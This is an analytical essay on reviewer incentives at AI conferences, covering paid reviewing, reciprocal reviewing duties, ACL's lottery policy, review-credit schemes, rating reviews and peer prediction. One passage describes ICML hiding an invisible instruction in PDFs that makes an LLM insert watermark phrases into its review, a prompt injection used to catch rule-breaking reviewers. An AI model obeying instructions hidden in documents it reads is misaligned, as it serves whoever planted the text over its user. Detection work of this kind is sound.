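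Paying thousands of people in dozens of countries would also involve contracts, taxes and, for some reviewers, immigration rules. Many doctoral students live abroad on student visas, which in the United States, for example, restrict paid work outside their university. *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (European Association of Science Editors, 2025) reports that *Biology Open*'s pilot cost between £50,000 and £60,000 for 20 manuscripts. Reviewers received £16,820 of this, £5,815 went on legal fees for the contracts, and most of the rest went on staff and software. Some of these costs would not recur.

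Free registration avoids much of this paperwork, but it is worth nothing to a reviewer who cannot travel and little to one whose employer would have paid for it. Sculley and colleagues add that a reviewer who has already earned free registration gains nothing from doing another good review.

The Learning on Graphs conference, a small meeting on machine learning for networks of linked data, offered its best reviewers large cash prizes, funded by sponsors, when it started in 2022. It also vetted reviewers in advance and gave almost all of them no more than three papers. Rieck and Coupette (2023), in *Evaluating the "Learning on Graphs" Conference Experience*, surveyed the participants. The reason reviewers gave most often for taking part was interest in the topic, followed by the prizes. Everyone who mentioned money also gave another reason. Most authors who replied thought the reviewers' standards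 were at least as high as at comparable conferences.

Only about a tenth of the authors and a third of the reviewers answered. The conference also introduced all three measures at once, and Rieck and Coupette acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of the prizes. The light load could explain the good reviews just as well. Rieck and Coupette think paying all reviewers under a proper contract would probably improve quality further, but they expect "administrative and fiscal complications" and say that impartial experts would have to check the reviews.

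IJCAI-ECAI 2026, the joint meeting of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence and its European counterpart, has come closer to the co-pay than any other large AI conference. Under IJCAI's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025), a submission was free if none of its authors appeared on any other submission to the conference, and otherwise cost $100. IJCAI reserved all the proceeds for its reviewers.

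The waiver protects newcomers with a single paper, but a student whose supervisor has a second submission must pay unless the supervisor does. A large laboratory with 20 papers pays $2,000, about the price of two registrations.

Reviewers receive the money as discounts, which IJCAI's *PPI Reviewer Benefits* divides into three tiers. The table shows what the discounts are worth at the early non-member prices in IJCAI (2026), which are $1,030 for regular attendees and $550 for students.

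| Tier | Main requirement | Discount | Regular | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Every stage on time, plus extra reviews | 100% | $1,030 | $550 |
| Silver | At least five assigned reviews on time, or three or more emergency reviews | 50% | $515 | $275 |
| Bronze | Three or four assigned reviews on time, or one or two emergency reviews | 25% | $258 | $138 |

IJCAI's *Call for PC Members* told reviewers to expect to write about six reviews. A regular attendee who wrote six and earned silver received about $86 per review, while someone who wrote one emergency review at short notice received $258.

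IJCAI's discount does little to encourage careful checking. The conference treats a review as good enough unless someone raised serious concerns about it, so a reviewer who submits a polite review on time without reading the proofs earns the same discount as one who reads them. Sculley and colleagues instead wanted to pay reviewers only after their reviews had been shown to be good.

The fee may have done more to limit submissions. GI's *IJCAI 2026* (2026), the German Informatics Society's daily report from the conference, gives 6,342 full submissions across several tracks. The program chair, Diego Calvanese, partly credited the fee policy with keeping the number down. MyHuiban's *IJCAI 2026* lists 5,404 submissions for 2025, so the total rose by about 17%, although the two counts may not cover the same tracks. Submissions to ICLR and AAAI grew much faster for their 2026 conferences.

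A fee should slow the growth in submissions, but IJCAI has long grown more slowly in prestige and size than the machine learning conferences, and authors could send their papers elsewhere. Even if authors had paid the fee for all 6,342 submissions, it would have raised $634,200, enough for about 615 full registrations. IJCAI promised to assess the scheme but does not appear to have published the results.

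## Can conferences make authors review in return for submitting?

Conferences that cannot afford to pay reviewers can instead require authors to review in return for submitting papers, a rule called reciprocal reviewing. The rule now provides many of the reviewers at the largest conferences, but it no longer brings in enough at every conference. Nobody appears to have measured whether authors who are required to review check mathematics less than volunteers do.

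If each paper needs three reviews and one of its authors writes three, the conference gets enough reviews. It falls short if a paper has no author qualified to review, if one author counts as the reviewer for many papers, or if reviewers don't submit their reviews. Most rule changes since 2024 have tried to fix one of these problems.

### From one volunteer to every author

In April 2024, ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service of the computational linguistics conferences, began asking for one volunteer reviewer per paper. Some large laboratories then named the same senior author on all their submissions. A laboratory with 20 papers received about 60 reviews and wrote only a few.

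ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* (2025) reports that the organizers then spent three cycles asking prolific authors to review in proportion to their submissions. Members of big laboratories did not always know about each other's papers, so they could not work out how many reviews they owed, and the reviewer shortage continued. Meanwhile, CVPR, the computer vision conference, had dropped such calculations and told every qualified author to review. ACL Rolling Review tested this rule on data from its February 2025 cycle, found that it would reduce the average load to about four reviews, and adopted it in May.

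| Conference | Who must review | Penalty for neglecting the duty |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR, from 2025 | One author of each paper, if any qualifies | From 2027, an author new to major venues may submit only one paper that lacks a qualified reviewer |
| CVPR 2025 | Every qualified author | Rejection of the reviewer's own papers |
| ACL Rolling Review, May 2025 | Any qualified author whom the organizers ask | The reviewer's papers sit out a cycle |
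| NeurIPS 2025 | One author of each paper | Rejection of the reviewer's own papers, and late reviewers wait longer for their own reviews |
| ICML 2026 | One qualified reviewer per paper, plus every author of four or more papers | Rejection of all the reviewer's papers |

These penalties are the most a conference can impose, and chairs use the severe ones sparingly. Rejecting a paper also punishes coauthors who did nothing wrong. When this happened at EMNLP 2025, the chairs seriously considered a way to let affected papers proceed, but they and ACL's ethics committee concluded that it would break the association's authorship guidelines.

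Withholding reviews is a milder penalty. Late reviewers at NeurIPS had to wait to see the reviews of their own papers when they needed to start writing their author responses. ACL Rolling Review's *Incentives 2026* (2025) introduced a similar rule for the January 2026 cycle. A conference can apply the penalty to everyone who misses a deadline and lift it when the review arrives. Software can detect lateness, but the penalty doesn't affect reviewers who submit on time without checking the proofs.

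ICML says it did not penalize authors who nominated an unqualified reviewer in good faith, and that it removed those reviewers from the pool. This is sensible, but it means a paper can satisfy the rule without adding a reviewer.

### When the duty stopped being enough

Requiring every qualified author to review can only be done once. After that, the supply of reviewers grows no faster than the number of qualified authors. ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) gives the figures for two cycles four months apart:

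| | January 2026 | May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 10,518 | 17,087 | +62% |
| Reviewers | 8,633 | 10,636 | +23% |
| Area chairs | 1,415 | 1,424 | +1% |
| Reviews needed per reviewer | 3.7 | 4.8 | |
| Papers per area chair | 7.4 | 12.0 | |

The last two rows assume three reviews and one area chair per paper, as *What is the purpose of ACL conferences* (Reiter, 2026) describes. With January's load per reviewer, the May reviewers would have covered about 13,000 papers and left more than 4,000 without reviews.

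The organizers lowered the qualifications for reviewers and gave more reviews to authors with several submissions. They made these changes after the deadline because it takes several days to work out which authors qualify. Some people had asked for a light load, not realizing that the request covered only voluntary reviewing, and received a heavy one. The organizers apologized, conceded that the extra work might make reviews worse, and let authors withdraw papers without the usual penalty. They could not reduce anyone's load because they had nobody to take over the reviews.

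### The ACL policy of September 2026

In September, ACL stopped trying to find reviewers for every paper and limited the number of papers to what its reviewers could handle. The policy, which ACL Rolling Review sets out in its call for papers, applies from the October 2026 cycle:

1. Each paper names a qualified "service contributor", who will work as a reviewer, an area chair or in a more senior role. This is usually an author, but authors may nominate someone else.
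2. The contributor must know the paper and confirm that it is ready for consideration at a leading conference. Contributors who repeatedly vouch for spam face sanctions.
3. The contributor registers within 48 hours of the submission deadline.
4. One person can support two papers at most, which means up to ten reviews or, for an area chair, 16 meta-reviews. If authors name the same person on more papers, the organizers choose two at random.
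5. All the other papers enter a lottery for whatever reviewing capacity is left. The organizers reject the losers without review.
6. No author may appear on more than 20 papers in a cycle, or be first or joint first author of more than five.

A contributor who drops out in an emergency must supply a qualified replacement, or the organizers reject every paper that the contributor supports or has coauthored. The exemptions that ACL Rolling Review had offered since 2025 no longer exist. A contributor must also finish the reviews even if the organizers reject the supported paper halfway through the cycle for another reason, such as bad formatting.

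This partly returns to the 2024 rule of one reviewer per paper, but the limit of two papers per contributor closes the loophole that large laboratories used. A laboratory with 20 papers now needs ten contributors.

The organizers justify the change by citing outright spam and the 38% of May submissions that came from authors with no available publication record. ACL Rolling Review also describes the 38% as submissions that contributed no service. The two descriptions differ slightly, since an author can have published something but not enough to qualify.

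To see how the lottery works, suppose that a cycle receives 1,000 papers, 380 of them have no contributor, and nobody else volunteers. Each of the other 620 papers brings at most five reviews or eight meta-reviews, half of what a contributor owes for two papers. A reviewed paper uses three reviews and one meta-review.

If everyone works at full load, the contributors for 107 papers can serve as area chairs and write about 855 meta-reviews. The contributors for the other 513 papers can write 2,565 reviews, enough for 855 papers. Once the 620 supported papers are covered, there is room for 235 of the 380 papers in the lottery.

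| Reviews per supported paper | Papers the cycle can review | Places in the lottery | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 855 | 235 | 62% |
| 4.5 | 770 | 150 | 39% |
| 4 | 684 | 64 | 17% |
| 3.6 | 620 | 0 | 0% |

(The load on area chairs falls in the same proportion.) The number of lottery places therefore depends heavily on how many reviews the organizers require from contributors. Cutting the load from five reviews per paper to four removes almost three quarters of the places. ACL also relies on volunteers who aren't contributors, and each one who takes on four reviews opens about one more place.

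Reviewers with a full load have little time to check mathematics, since ten reviews at two or three hours each take 20 to 30 hours, not counting long appendices. Asking for more reviews would let the organizers make the lottery more generous, but it would leave reviewers less time for each paper.

The policy first applies to the October cycle, whose papers go on to NAACL 2027 and COLING 2027, two computational linguistics conferences. ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Changelog* lists the lottery among that month's tasks. By late November the organizers had not announced how many papers entered the lottery or how many lost.

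### Reviews as currency

In return for submitting to ACL, contributors review papers in the same cycle. *ReviewCoin* (Welty, 2024) proposes letting researchers save credit from reviewing for later submissions. A reviewer would earn one digital coin for each review that an area chair approves, and authors would spend coins to submit papers.

Chris Welty, a researcher at Google, sets the price of a submission at the number of reviews it needs plus a tax that pays the organizers. For a NeurIPS track with 2,800 papers, the tax per paper comes to:

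| Purpose | Coins per paper |
|---|---|
| Area chairs | 0.5 |
| Senior area chairs | 0.25 |
| Extra reviews for one paper in five | 0.2 |
| Track chairs | 0.125 |
| Authors who borrow coins and do not repay them | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.125 |

Welty rounds this down to one, so a submission with three reviews costs four coins and the whole track costs 11,200. The rounding matters a little because the conference would pay out or lose about 350 coins more than it collected each year, so it would have to issue new coins or raise the tax.

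Nobody would have coins at the start, so Welty would announce the scheme two years ahead and issue about twice as many coins as one conference needs. Half would go to people who had reviewed for the latest conference, and half to reviewers at the next one, where submitting would still require no coins. For the first few rounds after that, authors without coins could borrow them by promising to review. If they failed to review properly, the conference would withdraw their paper.

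Authors could also spend coins to challenge some, but not all, of their reviews. If new reviewers upheld the challenge, the authors would get their coins back at the original reviewers' expense. Welty intends this to make reviewers more thorough, but authors have a reason to challenge only criticism. Reviewers could lose a coin for wrongly reporting an error in a proof but not for missing a real one, so the safest course for an unsure reviewer is to praise the paper.

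Welty expects people to buy and sell coins and welcomes this, since a market price gives researchers another reason to review. Trading would also turn payment in kind back into payment in cash, so a company could buy its way out of reviewing and a student could sell coins to pay the rent. Welty also foresees institutions pressing employees and students to hand over their coins, and thinks conferences may have to monitor hoarding.

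Saved credits are also a problem for a conference with a deadline, which needs tens of thousands of reviews in the same month. Researchers who have saved enough credits don't need to review that year. If many of them submit and few review, papers will go unreviewed even though credits cover every submission. ACL's rule avoids this by requiring authors to review in the same round they submit.

*Position: Want Better ML Reviews?* (Zhong, 2026) proposes a looser version, in which reviewers would earn points that several conferences recognize. A standard review would earn one point and an emergency review two. Five points would excuse a reviewer from an assigned duty, and 100 would give them free registration. Someone who wrote six standard reviews per conference would need about 17 conferences to reach 100 points.

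For unchecked mathematics, the most useful item on Zhong's list lets authors spend 50 points to request an extra expert when their paper is disputed. The expert earns those points, which comes close to paying a specialist to check a proof. But authors would only ask when they thought the expert would support them, and those with a shaky proof and four favorable reviews would not ask. An area chair with points to spend would be better placed to make the request.

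### Do submission quotas help?

Limiting the number of papers per author seems simpler than any of these schemes, but the current limits are too high to reduce the reviewing load much. ACL and ICLR 2027 allow 20 papers per author, and CVPR allows 25. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) cites ICLR's figures, which show that ICLR's limit would have affected fewer than one author in 500 the year before.

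The most prolific authors also seldom write the papers themselves. In Zhong's table of the most prolific names at ICLR 2025, one person appeared on 42 submissions, but nobody was first author of more than seven, and the 25th most prolific first author had four. ACL's limit of five first-author papers would have affected fewer than 25 people there. Zhong suspects that a quota mostly leads teams to drop minor contributors from the author list and submit the paper anyway, but acknowledges having no direct evidence. If so, quotas could make author lists less honest, since ACL requires a paper to name everyone who contributed substantially.

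A much stricter quota would reduce reviewing hours. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a conference with the level of disagreement that the two NeurIPS experiments found, and let each lead author submit only their two best papers. This saved 24% of reviewing hours, but about 6% of the papers in the top 3% were never reviewed. The benefit also depends on the assumption that authors judge their own papers more reliably than a reviewer does.

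### Do conscripts review well?

Zhong calls universal compulsory reviewing a "slow-acting poison", arguing that many authors contributed one specialized component to a paper and are poorly suited to reviewing general submissions. Zhong adds that they cannot decline when they are too busy and mainly want to avoid having their own papers rejected, so they write the minimum. This is plausible, but Zhong supports it with argument and examples, and does not compare reviews by authors who were required to review with reviews by volunteers.

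In the largest enforcement case so far, ICML rejected 497 papers in March 2026, about 2% of submissions, because their reciprocal reviewers had used LLMs after agreeing not to (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). One of ICML's two rules that year banned LLMs altogether, and the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their reviews. Reviewers under the ban had either chosen it or said they would accept either rule.

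The chairs used a watermark to catch reviewers who used LLMs. For each paper, they drew two random phrases from a list of 170,000 and added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to human readers, for any LLM to include both phrases in its review. The chance of picking a particular pair is below one in ten billion, so a review that contained both had almost certainly passed through an LLM. A person then checked every flagged review. The chairs estimated the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

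They found 795 such reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. ICML removed the 51 reviewers who had used an LLM for more than half of their reviews, and deleted all the reviews they had written. The true number of violations must be higher, since the trick mainly catches reviewers who paste the PDF into an LLM and copy its answer. In tests, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but reviewers could remove it or edit the text, and news of it spread during the review period.

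Of the 506 reviewers who broke the rule, 398 (79%) were reciprocal reviewers for papers still under review. This does not show that reciprocal reviewers are more likely to cheat, because ICML did not publish their share among everyone under the ban. If that share was also about four in five, they broke the rule no more often than the others. The chairs also stress that they were not judging the quality of the reviews. The episode does show that the threat of rejection failed to deter several hundred people from breaking a rule they had accepted. They probably thought that nobody would find out, and a reviewer who ignores an appendix has even less reason to fear being caught.

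Starting with its 2025 conference, ICLR required a reviewer from each submission. Its reviewers were no more likely that year than the year before to admit that they had skipped the details. The comparison is crude, because reviewers recruited by the rule could have been less honest about skipping them, and many authors were already reviewing before it took effect.

There is better evidence that reviewers from outside the usual pool can do well if the conference selects them carefully. Arbuzov and colleagues cite an experiment by Ivan Stelmakh and colleagues (2021), who recruited a small group of them for ICML 2020 and guided them through the process. Area chairs rated their reviews above those of the regular pool. These reviewers had volunteered, though, and people required to review for a conference with 20,000 papers usually have neither their enthusiasm nor their guidance.

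Requiring authors to review changes little in the volunteer's dilemma described earlier. It adds people to the pool but gives none of them a new reason to check a proof, and a heavier load makes each check a greater burden. As a modest remedy, ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Reviewer Guidelines* ask reviewers who can judge a paper's experiments but not its proofs to say in the review that they did not check the proofs. An area chair who reads this knows to look for someone else, and the reviewer loses nothing by admitting it. If conferences must require reviews from people with the wrong expertise, they could at least make this a required question on the review form.

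### Newcomers and small groups

Requiring reviews in return for submissions is hardest on people who don't qualify to review. In a large laboratory they can ask a colleague, but a student working alone, or a group in a country with few published researchers in the field, may know nobody who qualifies as a contributor. They then have to persuade an outsider to read the paper, vouch for it and take on up to five reviews. That person can do this for only two papers per cycle and probably has papers of their own.

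Papers without a contributor depend on the lottery. If the chance of winning were 17%, as in the third row of the example above, a paper would need about six attempts on average, or more than a year of ten-week cycles. ACL Rolling Review also requires a contributor for resubmissions, so a paper that wins and receives encouraging reviews must enter the lottery again after revision.

ACL considered letting new authors submit one paper without reviewing in return, but rejected the idea. Most of the authors behind the 38% were submitting only one paper, so the exemption would barely have reduced the overload. The organizers instead cite their wider reviewer criteria and planned mentoring, and promise more places in the lottery if more people volunteer.

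This is a fair answer to the objection about numbers, but a mentor or a broader criterion only helps newcomers who already have some connection to the field. Someone with a good paper and no connection still has to be lucky.

ICLR's 2027 rule still allows newcomers one paper without a qualified reviewer. In the simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, it blocked 3.6% of papers and saved about 4% of reviewing hours. Authors who had entered in the latest cycle made up 29% of the pool but led 76% of the blocked papers. A stricter rule, requiring every paper to have an author with a past acceptance, saved 10% of the hours but blocked one in ten of the papers in the top 3%.

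The simulation gives newcomers the same range of ability as everyone else, which probably overstates their ability. Among the papers that ICLR 2026 did not desk-reject, those with no author on its list of reviewers and chairs were about half as likely to be accepted as the rest. A rule against such papers would therefore exclude fewer good ones than the simulation suggests, although some would still be excellent.

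Arbuzov and colleagues would instead ask authors to supply a reader for every paper, whatever that person's publication record. The readers would rank ten short summaries at a time, and only the top 300 or so of every 1,000 papers would receive full reviews. Each paper would require about 3.4 hours of work from its reader per cycle, compared with the six hours of reviewing it takes today. Newcomers could do this work as easily as professors. But authors would get no written feedback on most rejected papers.

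Astronomers who apply for time on the ALMA observatory in Chile must rank each other's proposals, ten at a time. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a study of more than 8,000 of these proposals from five rounds, in which the rankings followed the same broad trends as those of the expert panels they replaced. The applicants disagreed with each other about as much as panel members had before discussion. ALMA began hiding applicants' and reviewers' names from each other at the same time, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. The proposals are also short and contain no proofs, so applicants who rank them well may still be poorly suited to checking the mathematics in a paper's appendix.

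## Can reviewers be rated fairly?

Raters can recognize a missing or empty review, and conferences have begun to reject the papers of reviewers responsible for them. Ratings of other reviews are unreliable. In the largest experiment on rating reviews, raters gave higher scores to padded reviews, authors gave higher scores to reviews that favoured their papers, and people who rated the same reviews often ranked them differently.

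Fair rating matters for the other reforms too, because paying only for excellent reviews, or giving credit only for approved ones, requires someone to decide which reviews qualify.

### Who could rate a review?

| Rater | What they know | What they usually cannot see | What might sway them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | The paper, including the weak points of its proofs | Who the reviewer is and how the reviewer treated other papers | Whether the review favours their paper |
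| Area chairs | The reviewer's name, all the paper's reviews and the discussion | The details of the proofs, for lack of time | A preference for reviews that make the decision easy |
| Fellow reviewers | The paper, which they have just read | Whether a comment is right about a part they skipped | Loyalty to their own verdict |

Authors are the best judges of whether a technical comment is correct, though they also have the strongest reason to say it is wrong. Area chairs have less at stake, but each oversees dozens of reviews. Fellow reviewers who haven't read the appendix can't judge a colleague's comments on it.

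### The NeurIPS 2022 experiments

In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) asked participants in NeurIPS 2022 to rate the conference's reviews. The 7,740 volunteers included authors, reviewers, area chairs and "external" raters, who had relevant expertise but had not handled the paper. The volunteers completed 24,638 ratings of 9,870 reviews.

Each rater gave a review an overall score from 1 to 7. They also rated from −2 to 2 how much they agreed that the review showed understanding of the paper, covered everything it should, supported its judgments and gave constructive feedback.

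To test the effect of length, the researchers took one review of each of ten papers and padded it by repeating the summary in other sections, copying in the paper's abstract and writing out the multiple-choice answers as sentences. The average length rose from 268 words to 755, with no new content. They then showed 458 external raters either the original or the padded version, chosen at random. The originals averaged 3.73 and the padded versions 4.29.

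To test whether authors prefer favourable reviews, the researchers compared pairs of reviews of the same paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. The two reviews were of similar length, and people other than the authors had rated them within a point of each other. In 418 such pairs, authors scored the favourable review 1.41 points higher on average. The other groups of raters showed no strong preference for favourable reviews.

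| Criterion | Gain from padding | Gain, in authors' ratings, from recommending acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score (1 to 7) | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Understanding (−2 to 2) | 0.25 | 1.12 |
| Coverage (−2 to 2) | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Substantiation (−2 to 2) | 0.31 | 1.28 |
| Constructiveness (−2 to 2) | 0.37 | 1.15 |

These effects are large compared with the differences in quality between reviews. Goldberg and colleagues also fitted a model that splits each overall score into the quality of the review, the generosity of the rater and a remainder particular to that rater and review. In the model, review quality has a standard deviation of about 0.76 points. Padding therefore raises the score of an average review by enough to put it in the top quarter. When authors rate a review, a recommendation to accept raises the score by as much as the gap between an average review and one in the top 4%.

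A single rating is noisy. In the same model, only about a third of the variation in area chairs' scores came from the quality of the review, about a sixth from how generous the area chair was, and half from individual opinion. Authors varied more in their generosity than area chairs did. With the same model fitted to the scores NeurIPS reviewers gave papers in 2014, quality accounted for about 45% of the variation, so reviews seem to be harder to rate than papers.

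Goldberg and colleagues also compared pairs of raters who had scored the same two reviews. Excluding ties, the raters ranked the two reviews in opposite orders 28% to 32% of the time, depending on the criterion, compared with the 50% expected from random scoring.

Averaging a reviewer's ratings over more reviews makes them fairer, but slowly. Suppose each reviewer writes five reviews of consistent quality, each rated by a different area chair. If the conference gives a badge to the tenth of reviewers with the highest averages, then under the model about six in ten badges would go to people who are really in the top tenth. After 20 reviews, about eight in ten would. Real reviewers write some reviews better than others, so the true figures would be lower.

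The raters were volunteers who knew they were in an experiment, and their scores had no consequences. With badges or penalties at stake, raters might take more care, but they might also cheat, for example by trading favourable ratings.

The questionnaire could reward a reviewer who found an error. It described counterexamples as a mark of an especially strong review and reserved the top score for reviews that, for instance, bring unique information crucial to the decision. But it had no way to reward a reviewer who checked a proof and found it correct. One of the ten reviews in the padding experiment listed a paper's convergence rate, a theoretical result, among its strengths. The reviewer's confidence score was 3, which meant that they had not carefully checked the mathematics.

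A 1998 study of a medical journal, which Goldberg and colleagues cite, comes closest to testing whether ratings reflect how well reviewers find errors. Researchers sent reviewers a fictitious manuscript with known flaws and asked editors to rate the reviews. The ratings were somewhat correlated with the number of flaws the reviewers reported. Nobody seems to have repeated this in machine learning with a flawed proof.

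### Rating the review before seeing the verdict

The two-stage scheme proposed by Kim, Lee and Lee is partly a response to these findings. It would work as follows:

1. Reviewers write their reviews in two parts. The first contains the summary, the strengths and questions for the authors, and the second contains the weaknesses and the scores.
2. The conference releases only the first part. It also gives the authors a review written by an LLM, labelled as such, for comparison.
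3. The authors rate how well each reviewer understood the paper and whether the questions show careful reading. They can also flag a review that looks like the work of an LLM.
4. The conference locks these ratings and releases the second part. The author response then goes ahead as usual.
5. The area chair sees the authors' ratings of each reviewer, along with the reviewer's average across all their papers.

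Authors cannot punish a low score they have not seen. This protection matters because some people do retaliate. After a malicious user leaked the names of ICLR 2026's reviewers, ICLR received reports of threats and harassment, and reviewers felt pressure to change their scores.

The protection is incomplete, since authors can often guess the verdict from the first part. A reviewer who lists one faint strength probably isn't recommending acceptance. Reviewers would soon learn to fill the first part with praise, and Kim and colleagues suggest a length limit to prevent this. They also rely on averaging across papers to dilute the effect of a few malicious authors, but averaging does not remove a bias that most authors share, because a strict reviewer would face it on every paper.

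The scheme works worst for a reviewer who has found a broken proof. Suppose the paper's main contribution is a theorem, and the reviewer discovers that a lemma behind it is false. The reviewer has few strengths to list, and the lemma belongs under weaknesses, which the authors will not see until they have given their rating. The reviewer could raise the problem earlier as a question, which some authors would take as a sign of careful reading and others as a sign of rejection. A reviewer who skipped the proof can praise the theorem, ask two sensible questions about the experiments, and might be rated higher.

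The low rating could also affect the decision. Kim and colleagues want area chairs to use the ratings to decide how much weight to give each review, so a lone objection to a proof could count for less because the review was rated poorly. They would exempt reviewers from ratings on papers that several reviewers score low, but that would not help a reviewer who was the only one to find an error.

Conferences would also use the ratings to award digital badges to the top 10% and top 30% of reviewers. Reviewers could display the badges on profiles such as those on OpenReview and Google Scholar, and conferences could use them to choose area chairs. Reviewers with persistently low ratings could lose the right to review or submit papers. Kim and colleagues say badges should go to reviewers who identify crucial issues, but they suggest measuring this by authors' ratings, which authors give before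 reading about those issues.

They also propose a "reviewer impact score", modelled on the h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers a researcher has written. It would treat reviewers as if they had written the papers they reviewed. The people who reviewed the Adam paper would get credit for one of the most cited papers in the field, even though it contains a false theorem. A reviewer who kept a paper with a false theorem out of a conference would get little or no credit, because few people would cite that paper.

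Kim and colleagues expect many reviewers to dislike being rated and recommend trying the scheme first in a workshop or small track. No major conference appears to have adopted it.

### Paying reviewers for agreement

Another approach, peer prediction, rewards people for information that nobody can verify, based on how their answers compare with the answers of others. It doesn't require anyone to rate the review. In *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review*, Srinivasan and Morgenstern (2021) designed a version for conferences in which authors would bid credits for a limited number of review slots and reviewers would earn those credits. Srinivasan and Morgenstern reject basing rewards on author ratings because that would encourage flattery.

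The simplest rule would pay reviewers whenever they agree. Suppose that one proof in ten contains an error, that each reviewer has a 20% chance of finding it, and that nobody reports an error in a correct proof. Ana finds an error, and the conference will pay her $10 if her verdict matches that of another reviewer, Ben.

| Ana's verdict | Ben reports an error (20%) | Ben reports none (80%) | Average payment |
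|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the error | $10 | $0 | $2 |
| Calls the proof sound | $0 | $10 | $8 |

Ana earns four times as much by keeping quiet. The less often others find the error, the more she loses under the rule.

Srinivasan and Morgenstern's rule pays for something subtler, which is how much one reviewer's verdict helps to predict another's. Once all the reviews are in, a third reviewer, Carla, estimates the probability of each verdict Ana might have given. The conference then shows Carla what Ben wrote, and she revises her estimates. Ana's payment depends on whether the revision made Carla's forecast of her verdict better or worse:

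payment = log(Carla's second probability for Ana's actual verdict ÷ her first)

In the example, if Carla found no error, she starts by giving Ana a 1.6% chance of reporting one. She lowers this to 1.3% if Ben found none either, and raises it to 20% if he reported one, because she then knows that the proof is broken. If Carla found the error herself, her forecast is 20% from the start, and Ben's verdict doesn't change it. The table gives Ana's payment when she has found an error, using natural logarithms.

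| What the others report | Chance | Ana reports the error | Ana calls the proof sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reports an error | 64% | −0.21 | 0.00 |
| Ben does, Carla does not | 16% | +2.51 | −0.21 |
| Carla does | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | +0.27 | −0.03 |

Honest reporting now earns a higher reward on average, because agreement on a rare verdict is rewarded far more than agreement on a common one. Ana also has no reason to invent errors, since she would lose 0.17 on average if she found nothing and reported an error anyway.

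But she still loses in the most likely case, when both colleagues missed the error. The rule offsets this loss with a large reward when Ben also found the error, so a reviewer who finds errors that nobody else can find would lose every time.

The size of the payments is also a problem. Most proofs in the example are correct, so checking them gains Ana only about 0.006 points per paper, on average, over calling every proof sound. To make a three-hour check worthwhile at $250 an hour, each point would have to be worth about $125,000. Ana would then be fined about $26,000 whenever she alone found an error. Paying in credits instead of money would not change these proportions. The second payment, which rewards reviewers for the accuracy of their own forecasts, has the same weakness.

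Peer prediction suits questions that reviewers often answer differently, such as how clear the writing is. Srinivasan and Morgenstern therefore order the questions by effort, from presentation through correctness to overall quality. Carla predicts Ben's answers one at a time, seeing each before she predicts the next. When she reaches correctness, she has already taken into account what his answers to the easier questions reveal, so Ana earns nothing extra for guessing correctness from the paper's polish.

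They prove that honest, thorough reviewing is an equilibrium, meaning that no reviewer gains by deviating if the others don't. Making no effort can also be an equilibrium. If Ben and Carla never read proofs, their verdicts carry no information, and Ana earns nothing by reading hers. The organizers can set the payments so that everyone earns more when all review thoroughly, but reviewers would still have to expect each other to be thorough. Unlike in the volunteer's dilemma described earlier, a reviewer has more reason to check when others do, not less.

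The proofs also assume that reviewers hold the same beliefs about how scores are distributed and know that they do. Srinivasan and Morgenstern suggest publishing statistics on each reviewer's past scores to make this assumption more realistic.

Srinivasan and Morgenstern cite experiments with mixed results. In one, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, gave more accurate reviews under a related payment rule. In another, participants learned to coordinate on uninformative answers, especially when those answers paid more than truthful ones. Srinivasan and Morgenstern say that their own scheme will have to be tested experimentally, and nobody appears to have run such an experiment at a conference.

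### Awards and reports in practice

Conferences rely mainly on area chairs to pick out good reviewers. Most publish lists of them, and some have added other rewards. ICML's program chairs promised free registration to the top 25% of reviewers in 2026. At CVPR 2025, outstanding reviewers who were presenting papers had signs on their posters identifying them as such. ACL Rolling Review's area chairs can mark a review as a ["Great Review"] if it is strong, decisive, helpful and well written, according to the service's statistics page, but a reviewer can meet these conditions without reading the paper's appendix.

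ACL Rolling Review also collects complaints from authors, in a way that takes their bias into account. Authors report a specific fault from a coded list, such as rudeness or an unreferenced claim that the work is not new, instead of scoring the review. The area chair then judges whether the complaint has merit. An area chair can check whether a reference is missing much more easily than whether the reviewer understood the paper.

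In March 2026 the service began offering reviewers REVAS, a program that comments on draft reviews. It looks for vague or unsupported criticism and, since May, for lazy objections, such as calling a method too simple. In the first trial, REVAS flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews, and ACL Rolling Review reports that the reviews improved after the reviewers edited them. This is weak evidence, because REVAS measured the improvement itself. REVAS reads the review but not the paper, so it cannot check whether a remark about a proof is true.

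### Penalties and appeals

CVPR 2025 gave area chairs a new label, "highly irresponsible", for the worst reviews. They were told to use it sparingly, for cases such as one-sentence reviews, LLM-generated text, or reviews irrelevant to the paper, and not for misunderstandings or differences of opinion. The program chairs investigated each case before rejecting the 19 papers mentioned earlier. The offending reviewers had either abandoned their reviews or submitted extremely poor ones, according to a repost of the announcement in CSPaper's *CVPR 2025 implements strict rules against irresponsible reviewers*. ACL Rolling Review noted, when it adopted a similar penalty, that CVPR would otherwise have accepted all 19 papers.

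ICCV, another computer vision conference, copied the rule that year. NeurIPS added a warning. Its chairs told reviewers when a review was poor, let them fix it, and threatened rejection only if serious problems remained. This seems fairer, and it also gives the paper's authors a better review.

EMNLP 2025 applied narrower criteria than it had announced. It penalized 69 of its 13,048 reviewers, about one in 190. Each had been assigned at least three papers, had submitted no reviews despite repeated reminders, and had given no notice of an emergency or delay. The program chairs called this a first step. Nobody lost a paper for writing a bad review, so no one had to judge the quality of reviews. ICML's watermark, described earlier, didn't require that judgment either, since it tested only for LLM use.

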